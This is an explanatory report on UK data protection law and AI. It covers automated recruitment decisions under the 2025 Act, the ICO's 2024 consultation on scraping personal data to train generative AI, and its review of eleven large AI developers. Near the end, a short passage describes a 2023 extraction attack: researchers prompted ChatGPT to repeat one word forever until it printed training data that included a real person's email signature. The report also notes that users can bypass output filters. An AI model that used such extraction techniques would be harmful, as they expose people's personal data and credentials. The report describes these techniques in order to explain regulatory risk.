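Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for 20 trainee manager jobs. It uses a tool that scores each CV from 0 to 100 and rejects the 1,700 applicants who score below 60, without anyone reading their CVs. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, calls such tools a "textbook example" of automated decision-making. The preamble to the GDPR had already named online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision with significant effects.

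Under the old rule, the retailer needed one of the three exceptions. No law requires a shop to reject trainees by software. Consent would probably fail because it must be freely given, and people who want a job are in no position to refuse. The retailer could still argue that automation was necessary to enter into a contract with the successful applicants. European regulators accepted in their guidelines that this argument might work for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. Here, a recruiter who spent two minutes on each rejected CV would finish in about 57 hours. That is expensive but feasible, so the retailer would probably have broken the law.

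Under the new rule, the retailer can rely on legitimate interests if the tool uses no special category data, as Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains. Filling its vacancies is a legitimate purpose, but the retailer must still show that it needs the tool and that the applicants' interests do not override its own. This will be difficult if the tool often rejects good candidates or treats some groups unfairly. The retailer must also provide the safeguards. If it does all this, the 1,700 rejections that were probably unlawful in January 2026 are probably lawful now.

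Suppose the application form asks about medical conditions and the tool uses the answers in its score. Health data is special category data, and the restriction applies even if a decision is only partly based on it, so one health answer among 50 is enough to trigger it. The retailer cannot rely on legitimate interests alone. Explicit consent would have to cover all the personal data behind the decision, and applicants would be no freer to refuse than before. The other route requires a substantial public interest, and filling shop vacancies is unlikely to qualify. So the result is almost the same under both rules. The retailer should keep the health answers out of the tool, or have a recruiter with authority to disagree with the tool decide each application.

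The case is harder if the form does not ask about health but the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, some of which will be due to illness. The ICO's test for inferred data depends on intention, so a retailer that never meant to detect illness may fall outside the restriction, although it could still be discriminating against disabled applicants under the Equality Act.

### What the employer must tell applicants and offer them

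The retailer's duties begin before anyone applies. Its privacy notice must tell applicants that software makes the first selection, explain in a meaningful way how it does so, and describe the likely consequences. After a rejection, the new law requires the retailer to have measures that:

- give the applicant information about the decision;
- let her make representations about it;
- let her obtain human intervention;
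- let her contest the result.

A general privacy notice does not fulfil the first of these duties. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, reports that the ICO expects people to receive information specific to their own decision. The retailer might therefore email a rejected applicant to say that software scored her CV at 48 against a pass mark of 60, mainly because it found no experience of managing staff. The retailer should also tell her how to reply and who will read her reply. If she answers that she ran a café for three years, which the tool missed because of her CV's layout, a recruiter should read the CV afresh and be able to reinstate her application.

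The quality of this human review matters more under the new law, because for most decisions it has replaced the ban as the main protection. During Reuben Binns's auditing project, the ICO warned that safeguards under the old law "cannot be token gestures". A recruiter who sees only the score of 48 and confirms it adds nothing to the decision. Speed matters too, because a successful challenge is of little use once the retailer has filled all 20 jobs. The Act sets no deadline for the review, though ministers can add one by regulations.

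### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO first audited companies that make hiring tools, and in November 2024 it published the results with almost 300 recommendations. Many concerned fairness, collecting less data and telling candidates how a tool would use their information. Some tools allowed recruiters to filter out people with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names. Some collected far more data than they needed and kept it indefinitely to build databases of possible candidates without their knowledge. The companies accepted all the recommendations in full or in part.

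*Recruitment rewired*, published by the ICO on 31 March 2026, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that agreed to talk to the office between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers mostly used automation early in recruitment, for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduates with little experience to compare. Tools scored CVs, written answers and interview transcripts. Some assessed candidates through games, and others predicted personality from the language, tone and content of candidates' speech in video interviews. The ICO found no employer using AI to detect emotions from candidates' faces or voices.

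Its main finding was that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Most described their tools as support for human recruiters, but a recruiter who studies the 300 CVs that pass the retailer's filter has had no part in the 1,700 rejections. The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in each decision, about each candidate and at each stage. It acknowledges that this conflicts with the reason for buying the tool, which is to avoid having recruiters read every application.

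Employers that did not think they were making automated decisions had therefore not told candidates about them or set up the required safeguards, although many had ordinary complaint procedures they could adapt. Their privacy information was often vague or simply pointed to the supplier's policy. Few regularly checked their results for bias. Some had not completed an impact assessment before they started, and many of the assessments the ICO read did not meet the legal minimum. Many employers relied on consent or contract as their lawful basis, which the ICO considers unlikely to be appropriate in most recruitment.

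The employers in the review volunteered, so they may have been more careful than those that did not. The ICO examined their procedures but did not check what happened to candidates, and it named no employer and described no actual case of harm. The employers' claims that automation sped up hiring and helped them retain staff are also untested. The law firm DLA Piper nevertheless told clients, in *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), to treat the report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow.

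### The guidance and the statutory code

Employers must apply the new law without final guidance on it. According to Slaughter and May, the ICO had promised to consult on a draft by the end of 2025. It missed that date, published the draft on the same day as the recruitment report, almost eight weeks after the law took effect, and closed the consultation on 29 May. Law firms expected a final version in the summer, but by July the timetable in the ICO's *Technology* gave winter 2026. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its work on the subject as forthcoming. The 2025 Act is already binding, but until the guidance is final, the draft shows only how the ICO is likely to read it.

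The draft will feed into the statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which regulations have required since May. Ministers made the regulations on 16 April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*, using a procedure under which regulations become law unless either House votes to annul them.

The code must give guidance on processing personal data to develop and use AI and to make automated decisions, and part of it must deal with children's data. It covers the UK GDPR and most of the 2018 Act, including the rules for police but not those for the intelligence services. The regulations define automated decision-making by reference to the new law but do not define AI. Beyond the Vote reports that Ian Murray told MPs no single definition had general agreement. The ICO will therefore have to decide whether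 a bank's old scoring formula counts as AI.

Before the code takes effect, the Information Commission must consult, assess the code's likely impact and submit a draft to an independent panel, which cannot consider national security. If the Commission rejects a change the panel recommends, it must explain why. It then sends the final text to the Secretary of State, who lays it before Parliament, and either House has 40 days to block it. Arnold & Porter expects the code to take effect in 2027. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO's call for evidence on AI agents, which will inform the code, did not close until 20 November 2026. An early date in 2027 therefore looks unlikely.

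Murray called codes of this kind "authoritative, non-binding guidance", but the ICO and the courts cannot ignore them. If the rejected applicant sued the retailer, the judge would have to consider the code's advice on human review. The retailer could still win by showing that it had met the UK GDPR's requirements in another way.

### The argument over relaxing the rule

Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government describing the new law as a "more permissive framework". The case for it is that the old exceptions were narrow and uncertain, which discouraged organisations from automating decisions that a machine could make quickly and consistently. A lender that can approve a loan in seconds saves money, and many of its customers will prefer a quick answer.

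Some evidence supports this. Firms told the ICO that they were uncertain about the rules, according to its *ADM impact assessment* (2026). In the ICO's public research, people accepted that automation could make recruitment fairer and more consistent, and were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs. They were warier of online tests of behaviour, and worried that automation might bring new biases. But the government could have addressed firms' uncertainty by writing clearer rules without lifting the ban, and that uncertainty shows little about how many useful projects the ban stopped. In July 2026, five months after the change, DSIT was still asking organisations for examples of abandoned AI projects.

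Civil society groups objected that the bill took away people's right not to have a computer make important decisions about them, except where the decision used special category data. That exception depends on the type of data, not the importance of the decision. A lender can let software refuse a mortgage on the basis of income, age and postcode, none of which is special category data, while a much smaller decision gets stronger protection if it involves a health record. Critics also thought the government had missed a chance to strengthen the safeguards, which a person can use only if she knows that a machine made the decision.

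The ICO's recruitment review is relevant to both positions because all the employers gave their evidence before the new rules took effect. If the ICO is right, many of them were making automated rejections while Article 22 still banned most such decisions. The government could infer that the ban was protecting few applicants, and that employers will now have less reason to pretend that a human decides. Critics could answer that employers who overlooked both the ban and its safeguards may overlook the new safeguards too. The critics' inference seems stronger, since the employers' main mistake was to think that the rules did not apply to them, and the 2025 Act does not correct that mistake. The review also does not show that a ban cannot work. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Article 22 led to an €825 million fine on Uber in the EU.

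Peers also worried about the powers the reform gave ministers. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State declare by regulations that a type of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement, or that a type of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect. A minister could, for example, declare that a recruiter's glance at a list of scores is meaningful involvement. The retailer's rejections would then no longer count as automated decisions, and applicants would lose all four safeguards, even though Article 22D forbids ministers to amend the article that contains them.

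Lord Clement-Jones opposed similar powers in an earlier bill that never became law, arguing that changes to the UK GDPR belonged in the bill itself, where Parliament could examine them fully (Clement-Jones, 2024). When peers debated the 2025 Act, one supported the principle of an amendment to remove ministers' powers to alter data protection law by regulation, but asked how closer oversight would work in practice (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Both Houses must approve any regulations under Article 22D before they take effect, but this is a weaker check than Parliament has over a bill, because members can only accept or reject regulations, not amend them.

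## Can personal data scraped from the web be used to train AI?

The ICO says developers may train AI on personal data scraped from the web if they pass the three tests for legitimate interests, the only lawful basis it thinks is available. After consulting throughout 2024, it warned that developers might struggle to pass them. People may never learn that a developer has used their words and pictures for training.

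In web scraping, a program goes from page to page, copying and storing what it finds. According to the ICO's *Generative AI first call for evidence*, most developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) rely on publicly accessible sources. Some scrape the pages themselves, and others get the data from an organisation that has already done so. Either way, the developer must make sure the collection was lawful. The copied pages include blogs, product reviews and social media posts, as well as material about people that they did not post themselves, such as leaked records or a stranger's complaint.

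### The consultation

Between January and August 2024 the ICO published five calls for evidence, each setting out a provisional view. It received 192 responses from organisations and 22 from members of the public, and published its conclusions in December (ICO, 2024).

| Subject | Call opened | Replies from organisations | Replies from the public | Position in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis for scraping | January | 77 | 16 | Changed on necessity and transparency |
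| Purpose limitation | February | 46 | 1 | Kept |
| Accuracy | April | 25 | 1 | Kept |
| Individual rights | May | 28 | 3 | Refined |
| Controllership | August | 16 | 1 | Kept |

The creative industries sent the most replies to each of the first four calls, and technology companies sent the most to the fifth. The ICO also held one roundtable each with creative businesses, civil society and technology firms. It reported that 61% of those who used its survey form agreed with its initial view on lawful basis. That was 19 of 31 respondents, and the ICO gave no such figure for the larger number who replied by email, so the arguments are more informative than the percentages.

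### Why the ICO ruled out five lawful bases

Article 6 of the UK GDPR contains six lawful bases that a developer might use. The ICO explains in *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models* why it thinks five of them do not fit scraping:

- *Consent.* The developer has no relationship with the people whose data it scrapes, and they could not have foreseen this use when they posted. People must also be able to withdraw consent, which might force the developer to retrain its model at great expense.
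- *Contract.* The people in the data have no contract with the developer.
- *Legal obligation.* No law obliges anyone to build a training set by scraping.
- *Vital interests.* Training a model does not protect anyone's life.
- *Public task.* A commercial developer has no official role. The ICO thinks a public body would be highly unlikely to qualify either.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of an American technology think tank, wanted the ICO to accept public task as a lawful basis for AI in the public sector. The ICO answered that the activity must be set out in law or belong to the body's official role. This leaves limited room for a public body to rely on public task if it has a suitable statute.

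Many creative organisations preferred consent, which would let a writer or musician refuse. The ICO replied that consent under data protection law is different from permission under copyright law, and that creators may not be free to refuse a more powerful company. Its other objections to consent apply less well to a company that asks people before collecting anything, though people withdrawing consent would still be a problem. The ICO limited its conclusion to "current practices".

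### The purpose test

The developer must first identify a legitimate interest. The ICO accepts that making money from a model can be one. It also accepts wider benefits to society, but only if the developer can produce evidence of them.

Several respondents argued that all generative AI is innovative and that innovation is good for society. The ICO did not accept this as enough, because a new product can also cause harm. The Center for Data Innovation argued more carefully that the ICO should look at the broad purpose of building a model, not at what people later do with it. This would suit developers of general models, who cannot know every use in advance. But almost any data could be called necessary for a purpose that broad, so the necessity test would exclude very little. The ICO kept its view that the developer's interest must be specific, even for a model with many uses. A developer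 may still put forward a vague or trivial interest, but that interest is less likely to pass the balancing test.

### The necessity test

The ICO changed its position most on this test. In January 2024 it wrote that it understood most generative AI training to be possible only with the volume of data that large-scale scraping provides. It saw little evidence that developers could use smaller, proprietary databases instead, though it invited views. The Center for Data Innovation supported this assessment and described scraping as the least intrusive way to train such models.

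Developers made a serious practical argument that scraping improved performance and helped to avoid bias and inaccuracy. Large models need huge quantities of varied text. A model trained only on newspapers and textbooks would have few examples of how people write to friends or describe a broken boiler, and it might serve some groups badly as a result.

Creative organisations replied that developers could license data from publishers, and that a company with a lawful alternative could not call scraping necessary. Their members would earn money from the licences, but the ICO found evidence to support the argument. Some publishers collect personal data directly from people and license it openly.

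The law firm Cooley called the ICO's January position "seemingly highly permissive". In December the ICO wrote that the necessity of web scraping was not a settled issue, which removed a presumption that had favoured developers. It now expects developers to explain why they cannot use another source, and encourages them to look for one.

Some publishers license data openly, but that does not prove that enough licensed data exists to train the largest models, and the ICO did not claim otherwise. A licence may also do little for the people described in the material. If a newspaper licenses its archive, the newspaper gets paid, but a woman whose divorce appeared in a 2009 article has no more say than before. This may be why the ICO's example was of publishers that collect data from people directly. Respondents also suggested synthetic data, which software generates to imitate real data, but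 the ICO could not tell whether enough of it would be available.

### The balancing test

A developer with a specific purpose and a real need for the data must still show that people's interests do not override its own. The ICO divides the possible harms into *upstream* harms, which come from collecting people's data and so taking away their control over it, and *downstream* harms, which come from the finished model. The model might, for example, produce false statements about someone or help a fraudster write them a convincing email.

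The campaign group Privacy International argued in *PI response to ICO consultation on web scraping by generative AI* that scraping is "invisible processing", because people do not know it is happening. They therefore cannot use their rights, and developers face few of the objections that might otherwise stop them. The group feared that an overly permissive reading of legitimate interests would leave personal data open to abuse, and suggested a public register of generative AI models.

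The ICO had described scraping as invisible processing in its first call, so it already accepted much of the premise. In December it went further, writing that developers will probably struggle to pass the balancing test where poor transparency stops people exercising their rights. Secrecy therefore counts against a developer both as a breach of the duty to inform people and when the ICO assesses whether the developer has a lawful basis. The ICO also reported that many developers were failing to meet their basic transparency duties. It did not adopt the register, but said developers should consider publishing enough specific information for people and publishers to understand what they had collected.

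Developers mainly cited the benefits to society. The Center for Data Innovation added that the ICO should assume people reasonably expect others to process data they have willingly made public. The ICO replied that the public may not expect a practice even if it is common in an industry, particularly when a company reuses data years later for a new purpose. It also said developers should consider financial harm, such as the work a fashion model might lose if a company uses her image to create a digital version of her for the catwalk.

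The way a developer releases its model also affects the balance. If people use the model on the developer's own platform, the developer can monitor them and block harmful requests. It keeps some of that control if other companies send queries to the model through a software connection (an API), but much less if others can download the model. Some respondents proposed licences and terms of use to restrict what users may do. The ICO accepts these as a safeguard only if they contain data protection requirements and the developer can show that users obey them. One respondent warned that this demand would have a "fundamental chilling effect" on open development. That is a real drawback, because a small developer that gives its model away may be unable to check how strangers use it, but the people whose data is in the model can't check either.

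### Scraping a public forum

Suppose a start-up wants to build an assistant that answers tenants' questions about rented housing, and plans to scrape ten years of posts from a public forum. Members use nicknames, but many mention their street, employer or landlord. The ICO might weigh some details of this hypothetical case differently.

The start-up should pass the purpose test if it says it wants to build and sell this assistant. If it says only that it wants to advance AI, nobody can judge which posts it needs. If it also claims the assistant will prevent evictions, it needs evidence, and it should check after launch whether the assistant does prevent them.

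To show that scraping is necessary, the start-up could argue that official guidance explains the law but does not show how tenants describe their problems. It should then ask the forum's owner for a licence. If the owner offers to license the posts after telling members about the plan and letting them withdraw theirs, the start-up has a reasonable alternative and will find it hard to defend scraping. The ICO did not say whether a high price would justify refusing the licence. Even if scraping is necessary, the start-up doesn't need nicknames, profile pictures or members' locations, so it should leave them out.

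The balancing test is the hardest. A member who wrote about her rent arrears in 2016 was asking other tenants for advice, and the landlords and neighbours named in the posts may never have visited the forum. If the start-up scrapes the site quietly and mentions "publicly accessible information" in its privacy notice, it will probably fail. It has a better chance if it:

- names the forum and explains what it will copy and why;
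- gives people time to object before training starts;
- removes names and addresses from the posts;
- tests whether the model repeats posts word for word;
- keeps the model on its own website, where it can monitor use.

If the start-up later lets anyone download the model, it should repeat the balancing test, because it can no longer withdraw the model or see what people do with it.

Even then, some of the posts the start-up uses may contain special category data. If a mother writes that damp in her flat has worsened her son's asthma, her post contains health data, and the start-up needs an Article 9 condition to use it, even if it never wanted health data. Civil society groups told the ICO that they could not see how a developer would ever meet one. *Summary of Written Evidence Submission* (Glenster, 2024), written for a Cambridge research centre that did not otherwise disagree with the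 ICO's approach, also asked for clarification. In December 2024 the ICO said only that it was scrutinising developers' use of such data, and it did not set out a fuller position until 2026.

### Shortcuts the ICO rejected

Many respondents tried to avoid these tests. Some developers said they had no interest in personal data and collected it only incidentally. The ICO answered that the law applies whether or not an organisation intends to process personal data. A developer who copies the tenants' forum to train a model on its English is therefore still processing the tenants' personal data.

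Other respondents argued that court rulings in favour of search engines should also protect AI developers, because search engines also crawl the web and copy what they find. The ICO agreed that the collection is similar but pointed to two differences. A search engine indexes and ranks existing pages, while a generative model produces something new from them. Search engines also let people ask for results about them to be removed, while AI developers have made similar requests difficult. The ICO wrote that the logic of the cases "may not be applicable".

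Some respondents argued that data protection law should not complicate the development of AI. The ICO replied that the law contains no exemption for AI. It also corrected companies that checked only for "personally identifiable information", a term that covers less than personal data does in UK law. For example, a filter that removes names and telephone numbers from a scraped forum could leave a post about the only bakery in a named village, and the bakery's owner would be easy to identify.

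Creative organisations argued unsuccessfully that scraping copyright works without permission is unlawful, so a developer who does it also breaches data protection law. The ICO agreed with the reasoning, but copyright is outside its remit, and data protection law helps creators only where their work contains personal data.

### Purpose limitation

Under the purpose limitation principle, an organisation must decide why it is using personal data before it starts, and must not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence* treated developing a model and building an application on it as separate purposes. Collecting scraped data may be a third. A developer who wants to train a second model on the same data must check whether this is compatible with the original purpose, which depends heavily on what people reasonably expected when their data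 was collected.

Shoosmiths' *Response to ICO generative AI consultation* (2024) supported this approach as a way to control the indiscriminate reuse of data, but developers said it was hard to state a specific purpose for a model with open-ended uses. Many respondents, including civil society groups and creative organisations, thought "developing a model" was too broad a purpose, and some civil society groups thought a specific one was impossible to define at the training stage. The British Copyright Council, whose members represent more than 500,000 creators and performers, thought it highly unlikely that a developer who had told people nothing could have considered purpose limitation. Banks and other financial firms feared that a purpose fixed during training would limit how they could use a model later.

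The ICO kept its position that "developing a generative AI model" is too broad a purpose. It acknowledged that purposes are harder to define early in development, and told developers to consider what kinds of application the model could lead to and what it would be able to do. Respondents of all kinds asked for an example of a specific enough purpose. The ICO did not give one, but said it would consider including one in its next guidance.

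### Accuracy

The ICO's initial view was that how accurate a model must be depends on how people will use it. Its *Generative AI third call for evidence* would allow a tool that suggests video game plots to invent facts about real people, but would require a tool that summarises customer complaints to be accurate about the customer. Developers should know whether their training data consists of facts, opinions, old records or AI-generated text, and should tell the companies and people who use the model about its limits.

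The ICO was particularly concerned about forums because it had learned that developers sometimes give more weight to posts that attracted a lot of engagement. On a tenants' forum, for example, the most popular post might be an angry, false accusation against a landlord, and the model would learn more from it than from a less popular reply correcting it. The ICO asked how developers could reconcile this practice with the accuracy principle.

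A large developer replied that it could not check the accuracy of the personal data in its training set because there was no reliable record to compare it with, and that using only verified data would make the model worse. Creative organisations and financial firms objected that they could not challenge the accuracy of data that developers kept secret. Respondents also disagreed about who should be responsible for false outputs. Developers said it should be the companies and consumers who choose how to use a model, while a financial firm thought developers remained primarily accountable for the model's quality.

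The ICO accepted that checking has limits but kept its position, because inaccurate training data still contributes to inaccurate answers. It did not settle how to divide the blame. It asked for clear communication between everyone involved, and said it had received little evidence on whether measures such as watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI output) work in practice.

### Individual rights

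Scraping may involve millions or billions of people, and the ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* acknowledged that a developer probably cannot contact each of them. Article 14 of the UK GDPR contains an exception for such cases. A developer who uses it must still publish specific information about its sources and purposes, and give people a prominent way to exercise their rights. The ICO gave the example of someone who wrote online in 2020 about a visit to the doctor and would not expect a developer to scrape the post in 2024.

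Developers argued that general public notices were enough. They also argued that removing one person's influence from a trained model was impractical because it would require retraining. They proposed filters that stop the model from revealing personal data in its answers. Some trade bodies relied on Article 11, which relaxes certain duties when an organisation cannot identify the person concerned.

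Civil society groups answered that people can bypass a model's filters, and that developers should not release a model that cannot uphold people's rights. Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* concluded that the major models could not uphold the rights in the UK GDPR, and that innovation did not excuse this.

The ICO moved towards the critics' position. It wrote that filters may not be sufficient because the data stays in the model, and that developers need a way to handle requests about both the training data and any personal data in the model. If they have no effective tools to do so, their processing "may be unlawful". A developer that relies on Article 11 must show that it cannot identify the person, and must let her provide details that would help identify her. For instance, a member of the tenants' forum could supply her nickname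 and the dates of her posts.

But the ICO did not declare existing models illegal or tell developers to retrain them. A developer may refuse an erasure request if it has an overriding reason to keep using the data. The ICO also had no proven technique to recommend. Researchers are working on *machine unlearning*, which adjusts a model to remove the influence of particular data, but respondents described it as mostly theoretical and the ICO noted that it did not yet scale to large models.

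### Controllership

Many companies build products on a model that somebody else trained. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* applied the existing test for controllers to these arrangements. Developers are controllers for training because they choose the data. When customers use a model they cannot inspect or change, the ICO thought that they and the developer would often be joint controllers, because the developer's choices partly determine how the model handles data. A company that downloads a model and adapts it on its own computers is usually a separate controller.

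A bank might send customer records to a developer to adapt a model for its call centre. If the bank understands and directs the work, the developer is a processor. If the bank has little influence over the main decisions, the two may be joint controllers. If the developer then wants to train its next general model on the customers' queries, it needs the bank's agreement.

Technology companies said that they were usually processors once a customer was using the model. One company thought joint controllership would confuse people, and a trade body warned that the stronger party could push its duties onto the weaker one. The ICO replied that joint controllers need not share every duty equally. It also rejected the argument that, because clients benefit too, a developer remains a processor when it uses their data to improve its own model. The ICO kept its position, and its only response to the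 concern about bargaining power was to tell the parties to record who is responsible for what.

### Questions the ICO left open

The ICO had asked respondents for evidence but received mostly argument, so it could not confirm either that developers need scraping or that licensed or synthetic data would replace it. It did not know whether the proposed safeguards work, because respondents did not provide enough verifiable evidence for their technical suggestions. It had long held that a model can contain personal data, but wanted more research on when this happens, which matters especially for models that anyone can download.

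The cost of the ICO's approach was also uncertain. About 100 respondents answered questions about it. Of those who gave a view on the overall effect, 35 expected both costs and benefits, 15 only benefits and nine only costs. The most commonly cited benefit was greater certainty about the rules. The more detailed answers suggested that using less scraped data would probably be a net cost to developers, but the ICO thought the sample was too small to draw conclusions about the market.

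The ICO promised to update its main AI guidance once Parliament had passed what became the 2025 Act. It had also warned in every call that it was not declaring any particular kind of processing lawful. Developers who had already trained models on billions of scraped pages therefore knew what the ICO would ask, but not whether their answers would satisfy it. One respondent said the genie was "out of the bottle" because the leading models had already learned from scraped data. The ICO did not say what should happen to those models. Its next step was to question their developers directly.

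## What changed when the ICO examined the largest AI developers?

While its 2024 consultation was still open, the ICO dealt with Meta and LinkedIn, which wanted to train AI on their own users' posts. Unlike a company that scrapes the web, a social network knows who its users are and can message each of them, so neither company could claim that telling people would take disproportionate effort. The ICO's concerns were how clearly the two companies had told people and how easily people could refuse.

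### Meta and LinkedIn

In May 2024 Meta began telling Facebook and Instagram users in Britain and the EU that from 26 June it would train AI on their public posts, photos and captions. It relied on legitimate interests, so users had a right to object, but they had to find a form and explain how the training would affect them. The ICO and the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in the EU, asked the company to pause, and on 14 June it agreed.

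Meta announced in September that it would resume in the UK. It had simplified the objection form and given people longer to use it, and it promised to honour objections it had already received. It said it would not use private messages or the accounts of under-18s. An objection still covered only what the objector had shared, so if a woman objected but her brother posted a photograph of her, Meta could train on the photograph.

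Stephen Almond, then the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk, said that the ICO had not given the new plan regulatory approval, that Meta had to ensure and demonstrate its own compliance, and that the ICO would monitor what it did. The ICO got Meta to improve its objection process but did not decide whether Meta passed the three tests for legitimate interests. Meta therefore cannot cite the episode as clearance, and a user can still argue that the training was unlawful. But Meta went ahead with the training, and a later ruling against it could not easily undo what its models had learned.

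The LinkedIn dispute began that month, when users noticed a setting, switched on by default, that let the company train generative AI on their data. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had exempted users in the EU but not in the UK, although the UK and EU rules were then almost identical. The ICO raised concerns, and within days LinkedIn suspended training on UK users' data. It resumed in November 2025, with a setting that lets members refuse.

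The ICO issued no formal notice in either case. It worked quickly because the companies cooperated and because it asked about notice and choice, which a company can improve without changing its plans. It had not yet asked whether companies needed the data. By December 2024, when the consultation ended, it had concluded that the problem went beyond social networks. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, Almond (2024) described "a serious lack of transparency, especially in relation to training data".

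### The supervision programme

In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to examine foundation model developers individually. It published the results on 8 October 2026 in *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. The ICO picked 11 developers based on how likely they were to be breaking the law, their share of the UK market, and whether they used higher-risk training data. It says the programme "ran over two years", probably meaning 2025 and 2026, since the strategy it belongs to dates from June 2025.

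X.AI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, dropped out when the ICO opened a formal investigation into Grok and paused its talks with the company. The remaining ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Most are American, but Cohere is Canadian, DeepSeek is Chinese and Stability AI, which makes image generators, is based in London.

The law firm TLT lists the five subjects the ICO concentrated on in TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026):

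- legitimate interests (Article 6(1)(f) of the UK GDPR);
- special category data (Article 9);
- transparency (Article 13 for data collected from the person, Article 14 for data from elsewhere);
- the right of access (Article 15);
- the right to object (Article 21).

The ICO chose these subjects after considering what the developers had told it and where it thought the law was uncertain. Accuracy is not on the list, although it was one of the five subjects of the 2024 consultation. A developer could therefore satisfy the ICO on all five subjects even if its chatbot made up accusations about real people.

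### Legitimate interests

A developer that relies on legitimate interests records its purpose, necessity and balancing tests in a legitimate interests assessment. According to TLT, the ICO found that developers had not identified a specific interest for each type of personal data at each stage of building a model. They offered little evidence that they needed the data and did not explain whether they could have collected their training data differently. They also had not examined their safeguards in enough detail.

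The ICO asks about each stage because developers use different data for different reasons. A developer usually first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, then adjusts it with a smaller, selected set that may include users' conversations. An aim such as "improving AI products" is too broad to justify the data used at either stage, and TLT warns that the ICO is unlikely to accept it without further explanation. The developer might instead say that it needs web pages to teach the model how people write, and conversations to teach it to follow instructions. It would then have to explain why it could not pay people to write sample conversations, or use synthetic data, instead of keeping what its customers typed.

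Developers also have to show that their safeguards work. A company that says it removes telephone numbers from its training data could plant 1,000 invented numbers, run its filter and count how many remain. If 30 do, the filter misses about 3% of numbers in that format. The company can then test whether the finished model repeats any of the 30.

Much of this was not new, because the ICO had already asked for evidence of necessity in its guidance and again in December 2024. The gaps it found in the largest companies' paperwork suggest that its published advice had limited effect until officials asked to see the documents.

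### Transparency

Some developers told the public only that "training data may incidentally include personal data". A reader cannot tell from this whether the company copied her blog, a court report that names her or a leaked customer list. The ICO also found that developers said little about the categories of personal data they used and scattered the information over several documents. Often people could not tell whether a notice was for users of the service or for other people whose data was used.

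National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports a more basic finding, that many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their training sets contained personal data. Without that understanding, a company cannot write an accurate notice or carry out a meaningful balancing test.

The ICO now expects developers to explain what data they use, where they got it, what they do with it and how people can object. It accepts a separate privacy notice for people whose data developers didn't collect directly from them, according to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*. A separate notice helps a photographer who has never used a chatbot and would not think to look in a chatbot's terms for information about her own website. It doesn't fully solve the problem that campaigners raised in 2024, because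 she would still have to suspect that the company held her data before looking for the notice.

Users are easier to reach, and TLT advises any company that trains on their prompts or uploaded files to say so clearly, check that the training is compatible with the reason they supplied the data, and tell them about any way to opt out.

### Access and objection

A user who asks for her data can expect a copy of her stored conversations, because they are attached to her account. If someone without an account asks for their data from the scraped documents, the developer would have to search billions of them for a name that other people share, that some pages misspell and that many leave out. The ICO found that developers still struggled to answer such requests, and it criticised some for taking a blanket approach to refusing them.

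The ICO now expects developers to offer clearer ways to submit and track requests, especially for people who did not supply the data themselves. TLT adds that a developer should explain any technical limits on what it can do and justify each refusal. The developer may still refuse a request, but must consider it first. For example, if someone sends the addresses of three web pages that mention them, the developer can check whether it copied those pages, even if it could not find every other mention of them.

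Timing matters more for the right to object, because a developer can easily drop someone's posts before training but not afterwards. The ICO's *Debunking data protection myths about AI* therefore tells firms to inform people before training, give them "ample time" to object and keep the process simple. Meta's changes in 2024 were consistent with this advice. The advice is hard to apply to scraped data, because the developer usually has no contact details for the people concerned. The ICO is still following research on machine unlearning and has not told developers to adopt it.

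### When the model itself contains personal data

People's rights would mean less if they stopped at the training set. The ICO's view is that personal data can survive in the embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text. According to Hunton, a model may fall under data protection law if it holds personal data in a way that could permit any of three things:

- *Singling out:* someone can use the model to distinguish one person across records, or to isolate the records about that person.
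- *Linkability:* someone can identify a person or group by combining several records or pieces of information.
- *Extraction:* someone can get personal data from the training set out of the model.

A man might write about his races on a running forum and, under another nickname, about his diabetes on a health forum. The model singles him out if, when asked about a runner who collapsed at a particular race, it gives facts that are true only of him. He is linkable if its answers let someone work out that the runner and the diabetic are the same person. Extraction is more direct, because someone types the opening words of one of his posts and the model reproduces the rest.

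Extraction has worked on commercial systems. In 2023 a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and the model eventually printed passages of its training data, including a real person's email signature. The ICO says such reports are becoming more common, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*. The ICO also pointed out that extracted text may include passwords and API keys (codes that let one program use another), which an attacker could use to break into other systems.

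The ICO will decide case by case, looking at how the model works and what safeguards reduce the risk. This is close to the position of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the board as saying that training data may stay "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Under the EDPB's (2024) test, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of anyone obtaining personal data from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. A developer can support a claim of anonymity by showing that it limited the personal data it collected, made people harder to identify, prevented extraction and tested the model against known attacks.

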